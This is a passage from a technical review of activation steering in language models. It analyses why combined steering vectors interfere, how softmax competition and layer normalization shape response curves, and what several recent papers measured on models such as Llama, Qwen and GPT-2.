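### Does fine-tuning make side effects worse?

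Steering may have fewer side effects in a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, than in one that has been fine-tuned. Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, compared the two kinds of model on social bias. Steering suppressed stereotyped answers in the pretrained models, as intended, but mostly suppressed unrelated answers in the fine-tuned ones.

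An overall score can hide changes in untargeted behaviours. Suppose a model gives stereotyped answers 50% of the time, fair answers 30% and irrelevant answers 20%. If steering halves the irrelevant answers and the other two gain in proportion, fair answers rise to about 34% and stereotyped answers to about 56%. Someone who measured only fair answers would report a success and miss the rise in stereotyped answers.

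Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning concentrates the activations in fewer directions, which brings unrelated behaviours closer together, so that steering one also changes others. Older evidence is consistent with this hypothesis. *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024) reports that training on human feedback seemed to make the model associate different forms of social bias more closely, perhaps because it learned to treat them all as one class of topic to avoid. The paper also considers this useful, since a vector for one kind of bias could then help with another that has less data. Claude 3 Sonnet was also trained on human feedback, which might be why steering a gender feature changed its scores on age. Nobody seems to have tested this by repeating Anthropic's experiment on a version that was only pretrained.

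### The arithmetic of two vectors

An off-target effect turns into interference as soon as someone also wants to steer the behaviour that shifted. Both depend on the angle between directions. Let u and w be two steering vectors of length one, and c the cosine of the angle between them. If a researcher adds both, the component of the total push along u is

u · (u + w) = 1 + c

and by symmetry the component along w is the same. At right angles, c is zero and each concept gets exactly the push it would get alone.

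*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the angles between vectors for five conversational tones at layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B. The cosine was −0.45 between the concise and expert vectors, and 0.46 between the casual and empathetic vectors. If all four vectors have length one and are added with a coefficient of one, adding the first pair gives each tone a component of 0.55 instead of the intended 1, and adding the second pair gives each tone 1.46.

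Raising the coefficients can restore the full effect of both vectors in the first pair, concise and expert, but it requires a larger total push. To get a component of exactly 1 along both vectors, each needs a coefficient of 1/(1 + c), which is 1.82 for this pair. The total push then has length √(2/(1 + c)), or about 1.91, compared with 1.41 for two perpendicular vectors. The activation has to move about 35% further for the same nominal effect, and moving it too far breaks the text.

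When two vectors point in partly opposite directions and one is much longer, adding both can push the model away from the shorter vector's concept. If w is k times as long as u, the component of their sum along u is 1 + kc, which is negative when c is −0.45 and k is above about 2.2. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the longest of their personality-trait vectors was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7, and 1.4 times as long at layer 14. Scaling every vector to length one removes this imbalance but doesn't change the angles between them.

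The vectors for the same two tones could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another, so changing the layer replaces one pattern of interference with another. The angles between vectors also don't match the meanings of the words very closely. Averaged over layers, the vectors for honesty and dishonesty had a cosine of about −0.52, though one might naively expect a value near −1.

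### Tests with several vectors at once

In 2024, Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots studied steering several behaviours at once. Ghasemi and colleagues describe this as the first systematic study of the topic, and quote its conclusion that simply adding the vectors was "largely unsuccessful". Later experiments give a better idea of what goes wrong.

Subbiah and colleagues, whose tuning of 36 writing styles came up in the previous section, took the layer and coefficient that worked best for each style alone and then combined styles in pairs. They compared four methods:

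- **Orthogonalized:** subtract from the second vector its component along the first, multiply each by its own coefficient, and add them.
- **Different layers:** add each vector at its own layer. If the two layers are the same, move the second vector down by one.
- **Tuned mean:** multiply each vector by its own coefficient and take the average.
- **Unit norm:** scale every vector to length one, take the average, and multiply by one coefficient that all pairs share.

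The results below are averages over the two styles, on scales from 0 to 100. The change is relative to the score the styles reached alone.

| Method | Qwen: trait | Qwen: change | Qwen: coherence | Llama: trait | Llama: change | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
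| Tuned mean | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of trait expression, and the first three also lost coherence. Interference could explain these losses, but so could excessive combined strength. Subbiah and colleagues had tuned each coefficient against their coherence threshold, so many of the vectors were probably already close to their limit. Adding two perpendicular vectors of equal length produces a vector 41% longer than either. Running one vector alone at 1.41 times its usual coefficient would show how much of the damage comes from length, but the paper doesn't include this comparison. The tuned mean halves both coefficients, which should avoid excessive strength. However, when the two styles have different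 best layers, it applies the vectors at separate layers at full strength, so its coherence scores can't show whether interference or excessive strength caused the losses.

The unit-norm methods have the opposite problem. Their shared coefficient is twice the average length of the steering vectors at that layer, but averaging two vectors halves the contribution of each, so each style is steered about as strongly as it would be by a typical vector with α = 1. With four styles, each is steered half as strongly as that. When Subbiah and colleagues combined more styles for writing emails and summaries, trait scores fell for every method, and with four styles, most methods showed no sign of the traits or scored below zero. Yet the coherence of the unit-norm methods rose, as one would expect if the traits were mostly being diluted. They suggest increasing the coefficient with the number of styles,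 though it would then need retuning for each number.

To avoid the overdose, Ghasemi and colleagues searched for the largest coefficient that kept the text coherent for each combination of vectors. With these coefficients, coherence under the plain sum stayed between about 84 and 89 out of 100. GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 0 to 10 for the traits. The tests covered five personality traits, including humour, empathy and flattery, as well as the five tones. This table shows the average gain over the unsteered model for the plain sum and ORBIT, their own method.

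| Model and test | Sum: 1 vector | Sum: 2 | Sum: 3 | ORBIT: 1 | ORBIT: 2 | ORBIT: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, tones | 1.95 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 2.31 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, traits | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 2.56 | 2.27 | 1.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tones | 2.78 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 2.93 | 1.37 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, traits | 1.60 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 2.19 | 1.78 | 1.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tones | 1.94 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.49 |
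| Llama 3.1 8B, traits | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 1.51 | 1.67 | 1.97 |

Some loss is inevitable here too, because perpendicular vectors that equally share a push of fixed length each get only 71% of that length when there are two and 58% when there are three. But the gain from the plain sum fell by more than this in five of the six rows with two vectors, and in every row with three. On Qwen's personality traits, the gain almost disappeared.

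The columns are only roughly comparable, because the judge's scores seem to depend on how many traits it rates at once. On Llama 3.2 3B, the unsteered score for tones is 3.80 when the judge rates single tones and 5.06 when it rates pairs, even though every tone appears equally often in both. A higher starting score also leaves less room for steering to raise it.

The averages also hide cases where one attribute gets stronger while another gets weaker. For pairs of tones on Llama 3.2 3B, the plain sum left the weaker tone slightly below its unsteered level (−0.08 points), and with three tones the weakest lost about one point.

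ORBIT replaces addition with a rotation. It takes the part of the activation that lies in the small subspace spanned by all the chosen traits' vectors, and turns it towards a combined target without changing its length. At each token, the target gives weight only to traits that the activation points away from. An optional extra push, included in the main results, helps where there is little to rotate. ORBIT worked far better than addition on the personality traits. With three tones, however, it was slightly behind the plain sum on two of the three models, and on the smallest model its weakest tone fell by 0.99 points, the same as with the sum. Rotation may not be the main reason for ORBIT's successes, because ORBIT also acts at every layer and chooses which tokens to change, while the sum is added at one layer.

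### Making the vectors perpendicular

Removing the overlap between vectors before adding them, as in the orthogonalized method above, did not eliminate the interference in these tests. The orthogonalized pairs lost 28.5 points on Qwen and 15.7 on Llama. The Llama loss is the smallest in that table, but it is only about 3 points smaller than the loss from putting the vectors at different layers, and each figure has a standard error of between 2 and 3 points. Coherence for the orthogonalized pairs on Llama was also poor, at 56.

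The arithmetic gives one reason. Subtracting from w its component along u leaves w − cu, so the total push is u + w − cu. Its component along u is exactly 1, as desired. Along the original w, it is

w · (u + w − cu) = 1 + c − c²

For concise and expert, with c = −0.45, the second component comes to 0.35, which is worse than the 0.55 from simply adding the vectors. The procedure preserves the first vector by weakening the second, and which concept comes first is usually arbitrary. When the two vectors point in similar directions, the procedure helps a little, reducing the second component from 1.46 to 1.25.

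Two vectors that start out perpendicular can still interfere in later layers, because adding a large vector in one direction makes layer normalization shrink the activation's components in other directions, and because the later blocks are non-linear.

Ghasemi and colleagues tried a related remedy. They rotated the activation for one trait, then for a second, keeping only the part of the second change that was perpendicular to the first trait's plane. For empathy and flattery, the empathy score rose from 6.75 to between 7.25 and 7.56, depending on the order, while the flattery score was 2.00, compared with 1.94 without steering. For concise and expert, the concise score rose slightly and the expert score fell from 7.50 to 7.44 in either order. ORBIT raised both scores in both pairs, but by much more for empathy and flattery.

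The flat score for flattery is weaker evidence of interference than it looks. Flattery did not change under any of the simple combinations tested, including those that made no attempt to separate the vectors, so the rotation may have been too weak to produce flattery even when used alone. The test by Subbiah and colleagues is also limited, because they could orthogonalize only pairs of vectors with the same best layer and used different layers for the rest. To show how much of the interference comes from overlap, an experiment would need to add perpendicular vectors at one layer while holding the length of the combined vector fixed, and neither experiment does this.

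## The view that competition between output tokens is enough

A response curve can rise and fall even when every step between the steering vector and the softmax is linear. Taimeskhanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) prove this for a model with no layers after the point where the vector is added. There, a word can lose probability while its score is still rising, because another word's score rises faster.

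### A model without later layers

Their simplified model keeps one vector h for each context (the text so far) in its training data. It multiplies h by a matrix to get a score for every token, then applies the softmax. Training can set each context's vector freely, with no layers to compute it, which is why the literature calls this an unconstrained features model. Steering adds αv to h, where v is a difference of means. The proofs rest on four assumptions:

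- The vocabulary splits into concepts that share no words, such as lowercase letters, capitals and Greek letters.
- Each context contains tokens from one concept only, though the next token may come from another.
- A token has just two possible probabilities, a higher one after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts.
- The model has learned these probabilities perfectly.

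Each unit of α then adds a fixed amount to the score of token z. The paper calls this amount the log-odds, but "slope" is easier to follow here:

M(z) = (average log p(z) after concept contexts) − (average log p(z) after comparison contexts)

A word that is ten times as likely after concept contexts has a slope of about 2.3. The assumptions guarantee that every concept word has a positive slope and every other word a slope of zero or less. The probability of z under steering is

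p(z, α) = p(z) exp(α M(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(α M(z′))

Suppose a model has three possible next tokens, "other", "joyful" and "ecstatic", with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Adding a joy vector at strength α raises their scores by 0, α and 2α.

| α | other | joyful | ecstatic | joyful + ecstatic | average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
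| 2 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.90 |

As α increases, probability first shifts from "other" to "joyful", then from "joyful" to "ecstatic". Someone who tracked only "joyful" would conclude that the vector stops working at around α = 2, even though the text keeps getting more joyful.

### Where the peak lies

Taking the logarithm of the formula and differentiating with respect to α gives

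d log p(z, α) / dα = M(z) − Σ p(z′, α) M(z′)

The sum is the average slope, weighted by each token's current probability. A token's probability rises while its slope is above this average, peaks when the two are equal, and then falls. In the example, "joyful" has a slope of 1, and the average reaches 1 when "other" and "ecstatic" are equally likely. This happens at α = ½ ln(0.90/0.02), or about 1.90, where the probability of "joyful" peaks at 0.23.

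The average slope rises with α because increasing α moves probability towards tokens with larger slopes. (Its derivative is the variance of the slopes, which is never negative.) It climbs from the smallest slope in the vocabulary towards the largest, passing every value in between exactly once. Each token's probability therefore has a single peak (Theorem 3.3), except that it always rises for tokens with the largest slope and always falls for those with the smallest. Some tokens peak at a negative α, so positive steering only lowers their probability.

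The peak's position depends on both the prompt and the vector. If the text is already cheerful, with "ecstatic" starting at 0.20 and "other" at 0.72, "joyful" peaks at α = 0.64 instead of 1.90.

Words outside the concept reach their highest probability before any concept word does, and some of them gain probability at first. Take a gloomy context where "sad" has a probability of 0.5 and a slope of −1, "the" has 0.4 and a slope of 0, and "joyful" has 0.1 and a slope of 1. As α grows, "the" rises from 0.40 to 0.47, then falls to 0.33 by α = 2. Although "the" is unrelated to joy and its score never changes, it gains some of the probability that "sad" loses. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) describes a similar case where steering along a straight line makes the unrelated token "friend" more likely. The paper proposes a different path, called dual steering, and proves that it changes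 the target concept with the least disturbance to the off-target distribution. The softmax alone can therefore produce off-target effects, at least on single words.

### The whole concept and the loss

Under Theorem 3.6, the total probability of the concept's words can only rise as steering strength increases, and it follows an S-shaped curve. The log-odds of producing a concept word grow at a rate equal to the average slope inside the concept minus the average slope outside it. This rate is always positive because the average inside is positive and the average outside is zero or negative. In the joy example, the rate starts at 1.2 and approaches 2 as "ecstatic" becomes the dominant word.

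If a concept's words all have smaller slopes than the rest of the vocabulary, its probability falls as steering strength increases. If their slopes are neither the largest nor the smallest, its probability approaches zero at both extremes of steering strength and may rise in between. An earlier theory by Park and colleagues predicted that the probability of concepts other than the one being steered would stay constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to different assumptions, and add that experiments which count concepts in sampled text can miss changes in words too rare to appear in the samples.

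Theorem 3.8 gives the cost, measured by cross-entropy. This is the usual training loss, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next. For small α,

increase in loss ≈ ½ α² × (variance of the slopes, averaged over contexts)

There is no term proportional to α because the perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of the loss, where the curve is flat. The variance of the slopes appears because equal slopes would leave every probability unchanged. In the joy example this variance is about 0.146, so the loss should grow by about 0.073α². Going from α = 0.1 to 0.2 roughly quadruples the increase, as the formula predicts. At α = 1 the true increase is 0.115, well above the predicted 0.073, so the quadratic rule holds only for small coefficients.

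This helps to explain why weak steering often seems harmless. The concept's probability grows in proportion to α at first, while the loss grows with α², so a small enough push makes the concept more likely with very little increase in loss. The paper concludes that steering always hurts overall performance, by which it means only the prediction of ordinary text. A steered model may still be more useful for a particular job.

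### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested a one-layer GPT they had trained, three sizes of GPT-2, and seven models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The 12 concepts included traits such as joy, evil and sycophancy, and topics such as maths and medicine. For the main tests, they made each vector from 500 texts expressing the concept and 500 that the model had produced from an empty prompt.

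To test the predictions about single tokens, the researchers raised α to 200 and plotted the eight tokens that were most likely at that value. Most had risen to a peak and then fallen, while a few kept rising. This is fairly striking because the selection favours tokens that are likely at high coefficients. The pattern also appeared when they used only ten texts on each side, and when they steered only the last token of the prompt.

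A rise and fall is a loose prediction, though, and other mechanisms could produce one too. The theory makes a sharper prediction about which tokens should win at high α, namely those with the largest slopes. This held for steering at the final layer but generally not at intermediate layers, where most people steer. At the final layer little more than a normalization and the output matrix remains, so the simplified model is nearly the real one. (The paper has a separate result for very large coefficients, which depends on layer normalization and comes up in the next section.)

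For whole concepts, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength. Gemma 3 12B judged whether each completion expressed the concept, and a single related word was enough, even if the completion made no sense. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but in the appendix the researchers call the prediction only "partially verified" and say it was true more often than false. Early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and "lying" gave messier results than "joy".

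In some of the exceptions, the most likely token over a range of coefficients was a dash or a full stop. The model then produced degenerate text with few concept words, and the concept curve was no longer S-shaped. In another, steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil produced a curve that jumped early, dipped and rose again, because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter prompt with examples of near misses removed most of the early jump.

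The loss behaved much more regularly. On a million tokens of web text, it was U-shaped around α = 0 for every model. It could have sloped one way at that point, because a chat model isn't perfectly trained on web text.

### Concepts as sets of words

Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption that concepts are separate sets of words is unrealistic, but defend it as a way to isolate the effect of steering strength. They also show that the main theorems hold as long as concept words have positive slopes and all other words don't. This condition is much weaker than the full assumption, and they think it is roughly true in practice.

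This view is more plausible for joy than for lying. Steering towards joy favoured "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", which are reasonable evidence of joy. Steering towards lying favoured "absurd", "thieves" and "truth", but a model can use words about lying without telling a lie. The permissive judge has the same weakness because it counts concept-related vocabulary. The tests therefore support the theory much better for vocabulary than for behaviour.

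### The missing layers

Proponents can answer the objection about missing layers by pointing out that the residual stream carries αv all the way to the output, whatever the later blocks add to it. How much those blocks matter has to be measured, and Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, provides some evidence that the direct route often has the larger effect. Billa applied the final normalization and output matrix to the steering vector, skipping every layer in between. In three models, the resulting score for the target token had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the measured change in that token's probability.

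The shortcut fails for facts in the middle layers of the network. On Gemma 2 2B, Billa tested five kinds of question, such as simple sums and capital cities. At layer 15 of 26, a small trained network recovered more than 70% of the answers for every kind, but the model's output matrix recovered none. Steering worked at late layers but had no effect at layer 15. The correlations also measure how well the shortcut ranks the effects, not whether or where a response curve peaks.

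*Belief Dynamics*, which found the S-shaped curves described in the first section, supports competition between concepts, but its results are hard to explain by competition between tokens alone. Its model, in which the log-odds rise linearly with α, predicted held-out behaviour with a correlation of 0.98 on Llama 3.1 8B. The language model answered Yes or No to questions about what it would say, and the persona's answer was Yes for half of them and No for the other half. In the simplified model, a vector adds the same amount to the log-odds of Yes on every question. If the questions within each half are alike, this can raise a low average match with the persona towards 50% but not past it, because a match below 50% means that the language model is more inclined to say Yes where the persona says No, and an equal push doesn't change that. Real steering did raise the match past 50% when the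 prompt included some examples of the persona, so the later layers probably turn the same push into Yes on some questions and No on others.

At larger coefficients, the relationship stopped being linear and the match with the persona fell back to 50%, even with long prompts full of examples. Competition between two tokens with fixed slopes can't cause this reversal on a single question, because the ratio of their probabilities keeps moving in the same direction as the coefficient grows. An average of 50% could also mean that the model gives the same answer to every question, which a strong push towards Yes would produce in the simplified model too. But that would explain only the fall, not the earlier rise, which still suggests that the later layers are involved.

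### When the concept itself seems to fall

Under Theorem 3.6, the concept keeps rising as strength increases, but Bas and Novak found that some judged traits rise and then fall. The two results may be compatible, because the theorem covers only the next token, while their judge applied a detailed rubric to the whole answer and may have marked down broken text. At α = 4 in the joy example, "ecstatic" has a probability of 0.92. If that stayed the same at each step, the next ten tokens would all be "ecstatic" about 43% of the time, and the text would express the concept strongly but be plainly broken.

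Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly distinguish token probabilities from how often a concept appears in sampled text. In their stricter prompt for evil, they also told the judge to reject gibberish, and the curve still rose. However, the prompt allowed repetitive wording, and its examples of evil text were little more than lists of words, so a rubric like Bas and Novak's could still give a different curve.

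Competition between tokens can also lower the concept's own probability if another token has a larger slope than the concept words, which the theory assumes never happens. Suppose that a full stop has a slope of 3 and a starting probability of 0.001, taken from "other". The total probability of the two joy words is then 0.10, 0.28, 0.56, 0.52 and 0.28 at α = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. It falls after α = 2 even though nothing non-linear has been added before the softmax.

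This may be why punctuation came to dominate the output in the tests. The instructions for the concept texts called for simple first-person sentences, while the comparison texts could be anything. Full stops may therefore have been more common in the concept texts, and the vector may have captured that difference. Comparing the slopes of punctuation and concept words at the final layer would be an easy way to check.

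## The view that vector length and layer normalization are responsible

Adding a steering vector usually makes the residual stream longer, but layer normalization removes the extra length before each later block processes the stream. The simplified model in the previous section has no normalization, so its scores can grow without limit as α increases. In a real transformer, increasing the added vector's share of a block's input reduces the share left for everything else.

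### What a block receives after steering

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) describes RMSNorm's division by length as moving the activation vector onto a sphere of fixed radius. The learned constants don't depend on α, so the division is the step that matters here. The algebra is simplest with a radius of 1.

Suppose that v is at right angles to h, and let r be the relative strength, ‖αv‖/‖h‖. By Pythagoras, the sum has length ‖h‖√(1 + r²). Dividing by that length gives

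(h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖ = [1/√(1 + r²)] · h/‖h‖ + [r/√(1 + r²)] · v/‖v‖

The first bracket is how much of the original content remains, and the second is how much of the new direction the block receives.

| Relative strength r | Length of the stream, compared with before | New direction | Original content | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 14° |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 27° |
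| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 4 | 4.12 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 76° |

Up to about r = 0.5, the concept grows almost in proportion to α and the rest hardly changes. At high strengths, the original content shrinks much more than the concept grows. Going from r = 4 to r = 8 raises the concept from 0.97 to 0.99 and halves the original content, from 0.24 to 0.12. That content includes the user's question, the grammar of the sentence so far and every behaviour that nobody meant to change. Adding v leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged in the stream itself, as the linear picture implies, but normalization shrinks that content in the copy that the blocks use.

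The damage is easiest to calculate at the final layer, where only a normalization and the output matrix remain. Suppose the prompt gives the right next word a lead of 5 points over a wrong one, making it about 148 times as likely. If the steering vector favours neither word, the lead shrinks to 3.5 points when the vector is as long as the activation (r = 1). When the vector is four times as long (r = 4), the lead is 1.2 points and the right word is only about 3.4 times as likely. The model will pick many wrong words over a long answer at those odds.

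Attention suffers more, because a head compares two positions and steering usually shrinks the original content at both. At r = 1 the part of the comparison that comes from the original text falls to 0.71 × 0.71, or half its size, and at r = 4 to a seventeenth. A token that led its only competitor by 4 points would see its share of the attention fall from 98% to 88% and then to 56%. (This is for a standard attention head, and it leaves out the new terms that the steering vector itself adds to the comparison.)

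Steering vectors needn't be at right angles to the activation. If c is the cosine of the angle between h and v, the new direction's share becomes

(c + r) / √(1 + 2cr + r²)

When c is negative, a small push along v cancels some of the stream's component in the opposite direction, which shortens the stream. With c = −0.5 and r = 0.5, the component along v goes from −0.5 to zero, and after normalization everything else grows from 0.87 to 1. Removing a concept can therefore amplify the rest, as long as the push is small enough to leave the stream shorter than it was.

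The softmax flattens probabilities as the coefficient grows but leaves the log-odds linear. Normalization flattens the log-odds too, because it makes the scores that enter the softmax respond nonlinearly to the coefficient. This could explain why the log-odds in *Belief Dynamics* stopped being linear at larger coefficients, though other mechanisms could have the same effect.

### Two vectors and one length

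Perpendicular vectors don't overlap, but they still share the same division. If several of them have relative strengths r₁, r₂ and so on, and all are at right angles to h, each one's share is

rᵢ / √(1 + r₁² + r₂² + …)

Adding two vectors, each at r = 1, gives each a component of 0.58 after normalization, compared with 0.71 for either one alone. The original content also drops from 0.71 to 0.58. Increasing one vector weakens the other, so raising the second to r = 4 reduces the first to 0.24 even though its coefficient is unchanged.

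Larger coefficients can't fully fix this. The squares of all the shares always add up to 1, so restoring both vectors to their original shares of 0.71 would leave nothing for the prompt.

At low strengths the effect is small, and two vectors at r = 0.25 each lose only about 3% of their share. Even at very high strengths, adding a second perpendicular vector of equal length reduces the first one's share by at most 29%. A judge's score needn't be proportional to a vector's share, but the larger losses that Ghasemi and colleagues measured suggest normalization at the point of steering accounts for only part of the interference.

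Vectors added at several layers accumulate in the stream. If the stream otherwise kept its size, sixteen additions of r = 0.25 in the same direction would total r = 4, and sixteen mutually perpendicular ones would total r = 1. This may partly explain why the sixteen-layer steering by Cao and colleagues broke the text at such small coefficients.

### The limit at very large coefficients

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove what happens if α keeps growing. They write the output scores of a steered transformer as

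scores(α) = LN(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ

where W is the output matrix and R(α) is everything that the later blocks contribute. Each block's input has a fixed size after normalization, however large α is. An attention block or MLP with a bounded input has a bounded output, so R(α) can't grow beyond some limit. The original h doesn't grow either. Once αv is much longer than both, they hardly affect the direction of the sum, and the scores approach

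LN(v) Wᵀ

for large positive α, or LN(−v) Wᵀ for large negative α. This is Proposition 4.1 of the paper, and it requires a non-zero vector at every position. The limit doesn't contain h, so the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the prompt was.

Billa uses the same calculation to approximate the effects of ordinary steering, but here it becomes exact. At α = 200, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found words such as "algebra" and "Pythagorean" among the ten most likely tokens for a maths vector, and "cardiovascular" and "clinical" for a medical one. Steering at middle or late layers produced tokens more closely related to the concept than steering at early layers did.

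The proposition may also explain why strongly steered text repeats itself. If the same large vector is present at every new position, the next-token probabilities are nearly the same at every step, so a model that always picks the most likely token will repeat it indefinitely. The repeated formatting markers that Cao and colleagues saw may be an example.

The best evidence for the proposition is Taimeskhanov and colleagues' finding that the training loss on web text levels off at large positive and negative α. In the simplified model without normalization, the loss keeps rising, because the probability of every token except those the vector favours most keeps shrinking towards zero. In the joy example, the loss on "other" would eventually rise by 2 for each extra unit of α. The levelling off doesn't directly show that the model ignores the prompt, but competition between output tokens alone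 can't produce it.

The proposition gives no coefficient at which this state begins. By the algebra above, the original content shrinks roughly as 1/r, so about 5% of it remains at r = 20. Most published steering is far weaker, so the limit describes the trend as strength increases, not the model's state at the strengths typically used.

### Why later additions count for little

Later blocks could in principle repair the stream after steering, but their outputs are sized for a stream of normal length, so they have less effect on a longer one. If the stream has length 40 and a block adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it, that vector makes up about 12% of the next block's input. After steering at r = 4, the stream has length 165 and the same vector makes up 3%.

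A block also cannot easily remove the steering vector by writing its opposite. It would have to write −αv at exactly the right length, and normalization has removed the length from the block's input. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) makes this argument for ordinary activations and concludes that old content in the stream is hard to cancel but easy to overshadow by writing something larger.

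Heimersheim and Turner had each noticed that the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and they were trying to explain why. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. Much of the growth seems to be built into the weights. When they fed normalized random vectors into the MLPs, the norms of the outputs still grew at about the observed rate from layer 30 to layer 43. They guessed that models learn this because it lets recent information outweigh old information. In some models from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the norms instead fell over part of the network. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that those models may have learned to predict the norm well enough to cancel old information.

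Growth in the stream also dilutes a steering vector. In GPT-2-XL, a push of r = 1 at layer 5 would shrink to about r = 0.2 by layer 41, and a push of r = 4 to about r = 0.8, if the later blocks added their usual amounts to the stream and neither amplified nor removed the vector. A vector added early has more layers in which to fade, but the blocks in between receive distorted inputs, so their outputs may differ from normal.

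### One coefficient at different depths

Because the norm changes this much, the same coefficient α gives different values of r at different layers. With a vector of length one, the α that gives r = 0.5 at layer 5 of GPT-2-XL gives only about r = 0.1 at layer 41. Someone who compared the two layers at equal α might conclude that the late layer is resistant to steering, when the push there was about five times weaker relative to the activations.

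Norms also grow across the layers of newer models, though not always steadily. Vu and Nguyen plotted norms for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and describe the growth as exponential. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) describe three phases in the same model: rapid growth with high variance in the early layers, a stable middle, and a steep rise near the output. Harmful and harmless prompts had similar norms throughout, so the norm does little to distinguish them.

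A raw difference of means partly corrects for growth in activation length. If two groups of activations get longer while the angle between them stays the same, the difference between their averages also gets longer. Scaling every steering vector to length one removes this correction, so the problem is worst when researchers normalize their vectors and then reuse one coefficient.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* gives the same reason for using relative strength. It experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, and the same α could be negligible in one model and overwhelming in another. It therefore tests every method that adds a vector at relative strengths from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. At a relative strength of 1, adding a perpendicular vector leaves 71% of the original content after normalization.

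Measuring a vector's strength relative to the length of the activations makes settings comparable across layers, but the same relative strength may affect two layers very differently and so may be safe at one and not at the other.

### A normalization step that blocked a vector

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, traced a steering failure to a particular normalization step. They used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's maths. In each run they trained one vector at one layer, left all the weights unchanged, and measured average accuracy on six maths benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors worked well at most layers but not at two late ones.

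| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Accuracy, random sampling | Accuracy, top token only |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 14.3 | 24.8 |
| Vector at layer 22 | 35.5 | 37.1 |
| Vector at layer 23 | 20.9 | 31.4 |
| Vector at layer 24 | 21.1 | 33.4 |
| Vector at layer 25 | 38.2 | 40.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 46.0 |

To find the cause, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at each point between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. Performance largely recovered once they inserted the vector just after the input normalization of layer 25. They conclude that passing through this normalization limits what the vector can do.

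This is direct evidence that normalization can weaken a steering vector, but it's weak evidence about why high strengths backfire, because the vector had too little effect rather than too much. It also doesn't show which part of the normalization was responsible. The division by the norm could have shrunk the vector, or the learned constants could have been small in the coordinates that the vector's effect depended on. Moving the vector also changes more than the normalization, because a vector added after normalization enters the attention block without joining the residual stream directly.

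Normalization alone also doesn't easily explain why vectors from layers 0 to 22 reached about 35 to 40 points, since the stream they affect passes through the same normalization. The blocks in between may have already turned their effects into a form that survived it. Llama 3.1 8B showed no comparable dip, so the problem may be specific to one layer of one model. When the model always chose its top token, the gap between layers 24 and 25 shrank from 17 points to about 7.

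### The case for keeping the norm fixed

If blocks respond to direction and not length, a coefficient is an awkward way to choose an angle. Vu and Nguyen use this argument to support rotation. They point out that adding a vector before normalization already amounts to rotating h towards v, though never past it. The last column of the table at the start of this section gives the angles. Rotating directly makes each extra degree count equally, and the same angle can have a similar meaning at layers with very different norms.

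Their method works in a fixed plane built for the target behaviour. For refusal, one axis is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests. The other is the main direction in which the refusal directions from different layers vary. At each normalization layer, the method rotates the part of the activation in this plane to a chosen angle without changing its length. The rest of the activation is unchanged, so the original content doesn't shrink as it does with addition.

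This protection limits how strong the steering can be. If an activation has length 40 and its component in the plane has length 4, rotation can give the concept at most a tenth of the total length, whereas addition at r = 0.5 gives it 45%. This might help to explain a poor result in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces*, which tested Angular Steering on expressing emotions. On a scale from 0 to 100, Angular Steering scored 18.1, 22.3 and 27.2 on the three models, compared with 16.5, 19.7 and 23.2 without steering. An ordinary difference of means scored between 58.6 and 78.9. However, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* presents a competing method, and Vu and Nguyen list emotion steering as one of the uses of Angular Steering.

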